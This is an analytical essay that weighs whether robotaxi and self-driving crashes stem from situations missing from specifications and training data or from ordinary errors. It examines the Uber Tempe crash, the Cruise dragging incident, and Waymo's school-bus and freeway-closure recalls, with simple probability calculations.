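The controlled comparison by Poh and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many failures in an unfamiliar place happen because the training data lacked that place. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 10.6% of scenes when it had not trained on the streets, and in 5.4% under the old split, when it had trained on most of them. The missing data therefore accounts for about half of those complete failures, or (10.6 − 5.4) / 10.6. The share is also about half for DrivoR and about a fifth for the third planner. The remaining failures would probably have occurred anyway. The same calculation for Boston and Singapore would give 90% or more, but the researchers had no version trained in Singapore for comparison, and its streets may be harder.

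Absence is thus a fairly good reason to expect a higher chance of failure, but a failure is much weaker evidence that something was absent, because vehicles spend so much more time in familiar situations. Suppose that missing situations make up a fraction x of encounters and that each is R times as likely to end in failure as a familiar one. Their share of all failures is

xR / (xR + 1 − x).

If situations missing from the training data make up 1% of driving and double the chance of failure, they account for only 2% of failures. If they make failure 50 times as likely, they account for 34%, and they reach half at 99 times. Situations as rare as those in Waymo's dataset, at 0.03% of driving, would have to make failure about 3,300 times as likely to account for half.

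DiffusionDrive already failed in 5.4% of scenes under the old split, so even if it failed in every unfamiliar scene, it would fail only about 19 times as often there. A ratio of 3,300 is possible only for a system that fails in fewer than one in 3,300 familiar encounters. A commercial robotaxi may well be that reliable with stopped cars and red lights. If so, situations missing from its training data could cause most of its failures, but experiments on much weaker research models cannot establish whether they do.

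## Accidents and recalls in situations no one had provided for

Investigation reports and recall filings are better evidence about vehicles on public roads than tests of research models, because they sometimes record what a developer had provided for before the failure. The cases that most support the claim each began with an unusual situation: a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, a pedestrian thrown from one lane into another, a city whose traffic lights had gone dark, a flooded road, and a police officer who dropped out of view. The same three questions apply to each case: whether anyone had named the situation, whether the data contained many examples of it, and what the fix changed.

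### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's developmental software was driving the vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

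The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the vehicle's records and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In Tempe, Uber let the software drive at night and at up to 45 mph, but only on routes Uber had mapped, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The road was dry and had street lighting, so the crash happened within the operational design domain. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and the software then kept changing its classification of her.

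| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
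| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as travelling along the lane for a vehicle in a lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which showed that the woman was walking steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and predicted that they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman as one.

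The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the SUV gradually. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

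Several people and organisations had already named the hazard that the specification seems to have left out. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Arizona's traffic statutes covered jaywalking. Uber prepared its operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met them. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, had tested whether a 2017 Volvo would brake for an adult crossing the road. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB concluded that anyone testing in a city should anticipate pedestrians who cross between junctions.

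A situation this common cannot reasonably count as unforeseen. The omission resembles the one Leveson found in the Mars Polar Lander, whose engineers knew about a false sensor signal that the software requirements did not mention. A defender of the claim could argue that "unspecified" should mean absent from the software requirements, even if people knew about the situation. Tempe would then support the claim, but the claim would be much less worrying, because Uber could have found this gap by comparing its software design with the training it gave its operators.

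The NTSB does not say how many jaywalkers appeared in Uber's training data. The test vehicles' cameras recorded continuously, so they probably captured many jaywalkers during 50,000 trips, though perhaps few who were pushing bicycles at night.

One of Uber's repairs added a category by letting the software give a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Another improved performance on objects the software was already tracking by keeping their earlier positions when their classification changed. The new goal would probably not have been enough, since the software must recognise a pedestrian before it can assign a pedestrian's goal. The two NTSB documents differ on why it failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The technical document attributes the failure to her being away from a crosswalk, in which case the missing provision contributed more to the crash than the table suggests.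 The final report attributes it to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

Uber later ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. It reported that this version recognised the woman from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version also contained other changes, so the test does not show which change made the difference.

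The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, a much simpler system, could probably have helped, but Uber had disabled it whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard 2017 Volvo XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. If a mass-produced car could handle the situation, it is hard to describe it as one that engineers had not provided for.

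The Tempe crash therefore looks like an ordinary error that weak safeguards failed to catch. The NTSB put even more weight on the safeguards, naming the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listing Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light changed, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She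 survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted technical analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this leaves functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448. The collision and the dragging have to be considered separately because different parts of the software were responsible.

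Before the collision, the robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. It predicted that she and the Nissan might collide, but its planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her. It sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, when it detected an object in the road ahead that it could not reliably identify.

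Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her entirely by commanding the brakes 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed. Yet Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left about two seconds to start braking. Exponent's comparison with human drivers is easier to accept. It allowed a driver 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a person landing in the lane, so most drivers would probably have hit her too.

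Koopman also makes a more ordinary criticism of what the robotaxi did earlier. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. He thinks this may have broken a California rule that tells drivers to slow down, or take other necessary action, for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The prediction was correct, so the acceleration is weak evidence of a prediction error, but a slower car would have had more room to stop when she came back.

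Cruise does not seem to have provided for a pedestrian being thrown into the lane by another vehicle. Koopman reports that staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the software could practicably have tracked her through the impact. The phrase suggests that nobody had written a requirement for this case, although staff were speaking after the crash and the blacked-out passages might mention an earlier one. Recordings of such an event must also be extremely rare. The situation also changes the correct behaviour, since a car may normally drive past a pedestrian standing in the next lane but should brake if another car is about to hit her. This is the best candidate so far for an unspecified situation on the narrow reading.

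Even here, whether the situation counts as unspecified depends somewhat on how it is described. "A crash in the next lane" is a much broader category than a thrown pedestrian, and a safety engineer could easily have listed it. Koopman argues that there were several warning signs that did not require predicting how she would fall, including a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane and a car braking hard beside the robotaxi.

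The dragging differs because Cruise had written a protocol for what its cars should do after a collision. The software estimated whether the impact was at the front, the rear or one of the sides. It treated anything the car hit as a vulnerable road user unless it was a motor vehicle or other large object, so it did not need to recognise a pedestrian. If it had correctly classified this as a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. But the car's body hid most of the woman from the laser scanners, which detected only one raised leg. The software classified it as a side impact and selected a milder response, pulling over into the outermost lane.

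The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane but moved anyway because the map mislabelled that lane's edge, an error that Exponent lists as a contributing factor. Such an error is ordinary on a mapped city street, whatever had happened in the seconds before. The protocol covered hitting a person head-on, but the company's recordings can hardly have contained many examples, so mistaking the collision for a side impact counts as a failure in an unspecified situation only on the broad reading.

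The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could look at the scene. They connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging entirely, and also suggests keeping a safety driver in the car. A rule against moving after hitting a person would have worked regardless of how she got there.

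Two general safeguards of this kind did help. The car braked for an object it could not identify, and it later stopped dragging the woman when it detected that its wheels were turning at different speeds. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. A developer can therefore reduce the harm from a situation nobody foresaw if the safeguard responds to something measurable, such as an impact or a slipping wheel. This makes the fact that nobody foresaw a situation weaker evidence that nobody could have provided for it.

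Cruise says it updated its software to address the underlying issues and filed a safety recall in November 2023. It does not say whether the new version can anticipate a collision between two other road users, so knowing about the fix is not enough to classify the case.

### A power cut, a flood and a hidden officer

Waymo's incidents did less harm, but there is less public evidence about them, and much of it comes from the company. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled and held up traffic. Yoshida writes in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that Waymo had not trained its cars for a citywide power cut, but she gives no source and does not explain why the cars stopped.

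If Yoshida is right, the outage is unspecified on the broad reading, but clearly not on the narrow one, because traffic law specifies what drivers should do at a dead traffic light. Koopman, whom she interviewed, calls the ability to handle one "table stakes". Yoshida lists power cuts with floods, snowstorms and earthquakes as inevitable events. A citywide outage does not change what a car should do at each junction, although it means many dead lights in succession and much confusion among other drivers.

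Cars with the same software tend to fail together, whereas human drivers react to the same problem in different ways. Koopman gives the example of a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in which 98% cope with a dead traffic light, leaving 20 in difficulty. The share that stalled in the San Francisco outage was almost certainly higher than 2%. Even if all 3,791 cars that Waymo recalled the following May had been in the city that night, 200 stalled cars would have been more than 5% of them. It is therefore unclear whether to count the outage as one failure or as hundreds. Counting it once is fairer here, since one change to the software or to the support staff might have prevented most of the stalls.

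Koopman proposes a full rehearsal in San Francisco, modelled on the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. The organisers of a drill start with a known hazard, but they may discover assumptions that nobody had noticed, such as a wrong telephone number for a hospital. Drills are one of the few practical ways to find unspecified situations before they cause harm.

The recall of May 2026, prompted by an empty car that slowed for floodwater and then drove on, is clearer. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all listed as defective in the filing. The whole fleet therefore shared the behaviour, but the figure doesn't show how many cars had encountered a flood.

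Because the cars could already detect standing water, this case is unspecified only on the broad reading, and only if deep water on fast roads is rare in Waymo's recordings. More recordings would probably not have been the best remedy, because the car detected the water and then responded wrongly. The planner may have been weighing the danger of the water against the danger of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road. If so, engineers needed to change how it compared the two risks. Waymo's interim restrictions on where the cars could drive do not show which explanation is right.

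Waymo filed the recall over manual traffic control on 19 November 2026, the same day as another over closed freeway lanes. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, briefly lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view, and was then involved in a collision. Waymo had already finished updating its software on 6 November.

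Traffic law requires drivers to obey an officer who is directing traffic, and people in cities often pass out of sight behind vans and buses. The combination does not seem to change the correct behaviour, because a driver who briefly loses sight of the officer should remember that the officer is still in charge of the junction. That rules out the narrow reading. The broad reading remains possible, because officers direct traffic far less often than signals do and recordings of them may be scarce. But if the car stopped taking account of the officer when its sensors lost sight of them, as the published account suggests but does not state, it made an ordinary error about a person who was briefly hidden.

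The software in Tempe and San Francisco had a similar weakness. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian it had followed for half a minute. Although the three scenes look nothing alike, better tracking of a person the software had already detected might have helped in all of them. This evidence is limited, since three companies wrote the software and Waymo has not described its fault in detail, but it favours the view that one repair can cover many odd situations. The argument from rare situations largely depends on that view.

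Waymo's 2024 recall over a towed pickup in Phoenix may still involve an unspecified situation on the narrow reading, since the pickup did not follow the tow truck in the usual way. Its recall the same year over a utility pole in an alley probably resulted from an ordinary error.

### How many cases support the claim

| Case | Unspecified situation? | Ordinary error involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No | Yes |
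| Cruise: pedestrian thrown into the lane | Probably, on the narrow reading | Yes, in the map |
| Waymo: power cut | Probably, on the broad reading only | Unclear |
| Waymo: flooded road | Probably, on the broad reading only | No sign of one |
| Waymo: hidden officer | Possibly, on the broad reading only | Probably |
| Waymo: towed pickup | Undecided, possibly on the narrow reading | No sign of one |
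| Waymo: utility pole | Probably not | Probably |

One of the seven cases was probably unspecified on the narrow reading, and another may have been. Three more count as unspecified only on the broad reading, if at all, and only if Waymo had few suitable recordings, which outsiders cannot check. Four cases probably or certainly involved an ordinary error, including the Cruise crash, which supports the claim more strongly than the other six. If "unspecified" meant absent from the software's own requirements, the Uber case would also count, and the two cases with by far the worst known injuries would both support the claim.

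These proportions cannot be extended to failures in general. The cases were chosen because they seemed to favour the claim, and strange incidents may also be more likely to become public. This selection should have produced a high share of unspecified situations, yet only one or two of the seven cases fit the narrow reading, which is some evidence against it.

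## Failures in familiar situations

The main rival explanation is that most failures of learned driving systems are ordinary errors in situations that somebody had already named and that the vehicles encounter routinely. On this view, robotaxis get into trouble mainly with stopped cars, buses, lane changes and roadworks, and would still do so if engineers had recordings of every odd event in the country. Under this explanation, traffic does contain many rare situations, but they don't cause most failures.

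### How an ordinary error arises

An ordinary error can begin at any stage between the sensors and the brakes. Perception may miss an object or detect it too late. In May 2026 a video appeared to show a Waymo car running a red light in Dallas. Waymo said the light "was heavily dimmed", according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Perception may also misclassify an object, as Uber's software did in Tempe, or lose track of it when something blocks the view, as a Waymo car apparently did with the police officer.

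A driving system can perceive another car correctly and still mispredict what it will do. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an opinion article by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, describes a Cruise robotaxi that turned left between two cars in June 2022. The robotaxi had chosen a feasible path, but halfway through the turn its software predicted that an oncoming car in the right-hand lane would also turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped in the junction, and the oncoming car, a Prius driving straight on, hit it. People in both cars were hurt. A left turn across oncoming traffic is one of the most familiar manoeuvres in city driving.

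The last kind of error is a badly weighted plan. In simplified form, a planner compares possible paths by adding up their expected costs and takes the cheapest:

J(path) = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(path)

Here pᵢ is the estimated chance that the path leads to outcome i, such as a collision or a traffic violation, and wᵢ is the weight given to that outcome. Engineers may set the weights by hand, or the system may learn them.

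Suppose a car on a freeway comes up behind a swerving truck, and the next lane may be closed for roadworks. With invented numbers, staying in the lane has a penalty of 4 and entering a closed lane has a penalty of 10. Moving over then has an expected penalty of 10 × p, where p is the estimated chance that the next lane is closed, so the car moves over whenever p is below 0.4. If the lane is closed but the perception system detects the cones poorly and estimates p at 0.3, the car drives into the roadworks.

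Engineers could prevent this by improving recognition until p rises to 0.9, or by raising the weight from 10 to 50. Raising the weight is quicker, but a weight that suits one familiar situation can be wrong for another. With a weight of 50, the car stays in its lane whenever p exceeds 0.08, so a few stray cones at the roadside could keep it behind the truck.

### Why a low miss rate can mislead

Ordinary errors may still matter in a well-trained system, even if its detector has a very low error rate per camera frame, because that rate is a poor measure of crash risk. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses an object in 1% of them. A single missed frame does no harm, since the tracking software can estimate the object's position from where it was last detected. A miss that lasts ten frames in a row is more serious, because a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in that second.

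If every miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing ten given frames in a row would be

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

A fleet of 4,000 cars, each with one object always in view, would process about 1.3 trillion frames a year. At that rate, a miss lasting one second would occur about once every 80 million years.

In practice, whatever caused one miss is usually still there a tenth of a second later. The sun has not moved, the pedestrian is wearing the same coat, and the van still hides half of them. Suppose that after one missed frame the detector has a 90% chance of missing the next one too, while the overall miss rate stays at 1%. The chance of missing ten given frames in a row is then

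0.01 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.004,

or about one in 260. A car that always had an object in view would lose it for at least a second about every four minutes. In the extreme case, the detector could miss one pedestrian in a hundred from start to finish and detect all the others perfectly. That detector also has a miss rate of 1%, and a test that reports only the average cannot tell it from the harmless one.

These numbers are invented, and a commercial robotaxi should do far better, partly because it combines several kinds of sensor that rarely fail for the same reason. That protection depends on how the software combines their data. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus, which has a joint in the middle. According to IEEE Spectrum, many experts had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with cameras, radar and laser scanners. Cruise attributed the crash to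 a faulty model that estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. The laser scanner had located the rear correctly, but the model rejected its data.

The article attributes the crash to "model drift", in which a trained model becomes outdated as the world changes, for example when a fleet moves to a city with different buses. That would make missing data the cause. But articulated buses were not new to San Francisco, where Cruise had been driving for years, and any list of vehicle types would include them. Cruise may still have had too few examples of this particular view of one, so the broad reading remains possible. The more basic error was that the system relied on an estimate of where the bus should be instead of a measurement of where it was, which could cause trouble with any vehicle of unusual length.

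### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Developers are very unlikely to have overlooked this rule, and the buses are large, yellow and on the road every school day. Any trouble Waymo's cars had with them is therefore hard to attribute to an unspecified situation.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation, the bus had its lights flashing and had extended its stop arm and its crossing control arm, a bar that keeps children away from the front bumper. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down its left side. Waymo's cars were covering about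 two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by early December. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools recorded another six.

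Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, a car that was stopping for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The system already had rules for stopping for school buses and for not holding them up, so the failure Waymo describes came from applying the wrong rule, not from a gap in the data.

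The timing is good evidence against missing data as the cause. The rule about priority vehicles predated the August release, and examples of school buses are unlikely to have been removed from the training data that summer. The release does not explain every case, though. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying an increase in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses, so some cars were already passing them before the increase.

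The car should stay where it is until the stopped school bus turns its lights off, even if it seems to be blocking the bus's path. This combination may well be rare in the recordings, but describing the situation more closely does not support the claim, because the car should still do the same thing.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and said it believed that its cars now handled such buses better than human drivers do. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the Austin district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made updates to resolve the problem. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo installed it gradually. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. It also tried to help Waymo train the cars to stop for buses,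 but this failed, as Koopman notes. If extra examples of school buses did not help, a shortage of examples was probably not the main cause of the failures, although the evidence would be stronger if Waymo had published how it used them.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car on a four-lane road in Austin, in clear weather and daylight. The car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

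The wording of the question shows that the software had a category for this situation. It could not determine whether the category applied, so it referred the question to a person, as its designers intended, and the person answered wrongly. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Evidently, a situation can be mishandled even when it is familiar to everyone on the road and covered by a clear rule.

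In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus safety violations happened after the company said the remedy was fully in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

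Most violations came after the fix, but this does not show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in general use for about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, perhaps eight months of it in term time. Even if the fix had halved the weekly rate, about two-thirds of the violations would have come afterwards. Waymo's own defence weakens this explanation. If the violations stopped in March along with the citations, the later ones fell within about four months. For them to be the majority, the weekly rate in those months must have been more than about half the rate before the fix.

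Austin's city dashboard listed 31 incidents involving automated vehicles in 2026 by mid-May, Dallas Observer reports, and two of them were failures to stop for a school bus. That is far fewer than the 19 the school district counted the previous autumn, but it is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's statement unless the dashboard missed many violations or the later ones happened elsewhere. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the query is also meant to identify what caused the incidents after the remedy. So far, the only documented causes are the planning fault and the remote worker's mistake, and neither was a situation missing from a specification or a dataset.

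### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway roadworks are harder to classify because drivers encounter them routinely, but individual sites vary a good deal. Waymo's robotaxis began driving on freeways in November 2025, around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. In 2026 they repeatedly entered lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Events | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
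| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not given | 8 | Entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | Not given | 3 | Entered closed lanes |

The first three rows come from Waymo's NHTSA filing for the June recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo states that the cars could enter construction zones at speed because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area events, Waymo lists both causes but does not say how many of the seven cars had each problem.

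It may not be possible to separate the two. In the example of the swerving truck, the car entered the closed lane because the estimate of p was poor and the weight was modest, and correcting either would have kept it out. Waymo addressed both. Its new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to spot planned closures in advance and gave remote assistance a larger role if a car got into one.

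In an account from May, passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that the car sped up even though there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased it before it left the highway. By his description, there were plenty of warnings for the sensors to detect.

Waymo started to return its cars to the freeways on 25 June and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June, before the incidents of October and November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. It said the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction. The department named two incidents, one in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and one in which another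 car tried to pass the highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates these to 5 and 6 November.

Waymo then suspended freeway driving in every city and filed another recall on 19 November. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, across the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

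On one reading, Waymo handled a known kind of situation badly. Driver's handbooks cover roadworks, crews mark them with standard signs and cones, and the Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so someone could have added them to the map. When Waymo described its remedy, it mentioned better recognition and better priorities for a kind of zone the software already covered, which fits this reading.

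The other reading is that "construction zone" covers an endless variety of layouts. Crews may close a ramp with signs, a lane with cones, or a whole carriageway with a moving line of police cars, and the arrangement can change overnight. If so, each fix would handle the layouts that prompted it but leave others to cause failures the next month. Waymo's explanation, as reported by The Straits Times, is closer to this reading, since the company attributed the November recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep going.

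Fifteen of the 24 events happened on three days. If each car had a small, independent chance of misreading any closure, the events should have been spread more evenly over the year's roadworks. It seems more likely that one car after another failed at the same few closures. This fits both readings, since those closures may have had layouts that were new to the software, or they may have been ordinary closures that happened to expose the faulty priorities. If each cluster came from a single closure, the 24 events represent about a dozen separate problems.

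The narrow reading fails in both cases, since the category had a name, standard markings and, after June, its own recall. The broad reading might hold, because Waymo had driven passengers on freeways for only five months before the first of these events, and its recordings may have contained few closures of the relevant kinds. More recordings would help with recognition, and one research planner recovered most of its shortfall after training on work zones from ten cities. More recordings would help less if a planner recognised the closure but still ranked another hazard above it. Waymo has not published how often the cars entered zones they had already recognised, which would settle the question.

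### Lane changes, slow cars and fixed objects

The clearest examples of ordinary driving errors under federal investigation come from Avride, an Austin start-up that supplies robotaxis for Uber's service in Dallas. The Dallas Observer reports that Avride's vehicles had 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas from the beginning of December 2025 until the investigation opened in May 2026. Federal investigators watched video of each crash and saw the vehicles merge into neighbouring lanes or cars, fail to slow down behind other cars, and hit stationary objects. The investigators write that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

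Changing lanes and slowing for the car in front make up most of driving, and any dataset contains enormous numbers of examples of both, so these situations can't be called unspecified. The crashes happened mainly in Dallas, where the service was new, but a slower car ahead poses the same problem there as in Austin. A person was monitoring the system during every crash and did not prevent it. The record also understates the system's errors, because it leaves out any that the monitors caught.

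This evidence is limited because the investigation had only just begun, the worst outcome was one alleged minor injury, and a crash rate cannot be calculated from the 16 crashes without a mileage figure. Earlier crashes involving other companies' vehicles look similar. IEEE Spectrum blames faulty software for the crashes of a Pony.ai driverless car that hit a sign in October 2021 and a TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier in April 2022.

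Software can also react to an obstacle that is not there. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints that Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y braked suddenly for no apparent reason. Those cars had driver assistance at the time, not an automated driving system. More recently, the agency opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. That investigation is too new to have identified causes.

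We would expect crashes like Avride's if engineers deal with common situations first and Avride had not finished doing so. They don't show that a mature fleet fails in the same way. Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed lanes involve subtler mistakes, in which the car often had the relevant information but its software prioritized the wrong one of two considerations. If Waymo's engineers have largely solved slowing for the car ahead, their remaining errors in ordinary situations should be of this kind. These may be harder to remove, since changing one priority can disrupt another.

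### The child in Santa Monica

In one case, whether the system made an error is disputed. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries.

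Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the company considers this a significantly slower and less severe impact than an attentive human driver would have caused. Waymo's claim is about how the car reacted, but NHTSA is asking whether it was appropriately cautious in the seconds before, near a school with young pedestrians about. The agency also expects to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones, whether they keep to the speed limit there, and what the car did after the impact.

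Waymo's own figures show how much can depend on that earlier choice of speed. For a given braking force and distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount. Here the fall was at least

17² − 6² = 253,

and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car that began to brake equally hard at the same point, but from about 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching the child. This is a rough calculation that ignores the child's own movement, and it relies on the company's figures. It does suggest that the car could have reacted superbly and still been going slightly too fast for the street. It also suggests that the difference was about 1 mph, which few human drivers would think of as carelessness.

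Scenario catalogues routinely include a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked vehicle, and the car could have taken the school, the hour and the double-parked cars into account in advance. If investigators find that it should have driven more slowly, the crash was an ordinary planning error. If it drove with proper care, the system did not fail, and the crash should not be counted in either category.

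## Which failures become public

Waymo had to report the collision with the child in Santa Monica to federal regulators within five days because its car had struck a pedestrian. The federal reporting order does not cover a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone, and outsiders know about many of those violations only because the Austin school district counted them. Most evidence about robotaxi failures has been selected in similar ways. If strange failures are more likely to become public than ordinary ones, people who follow the news will overestimate their share of all failures.

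### Bystanders, journalists and databases

A failure reaches the public on video only if somebody is there to film it and can see that something is wrong. Both conditions were met in November 2026, when a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. The highway patrol was holding back traffic to clear debris, and several officers had to block the car with their cruisers. The footage drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Freedom Bunker quotes a post saying "High speed + edge case = extremely dangerous" and guesses that Waymo's driving on surface streets is almost flawless.

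If a robotaxi detects a cyclist half a second late but still stops in time, a bystander would notice nothing odd, though an engineer would want to know. Many ordinary errors probably go unnoticed in this way, so public videos of failures are likely to over-represent unusual scenes.

Press interest also seems to depend heavily on who was hurt or might have been, so some ordinary errors have a high chance of publicity. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes the uproar after a Waymo car killed a popular convenience-store cat in San Francisco, which prompted a city supervisor to demand that county voters get a say over robotaxis. A small animal in the street is a familiar hazard, and so is a stopped school bus, which also attracted wide coverage.

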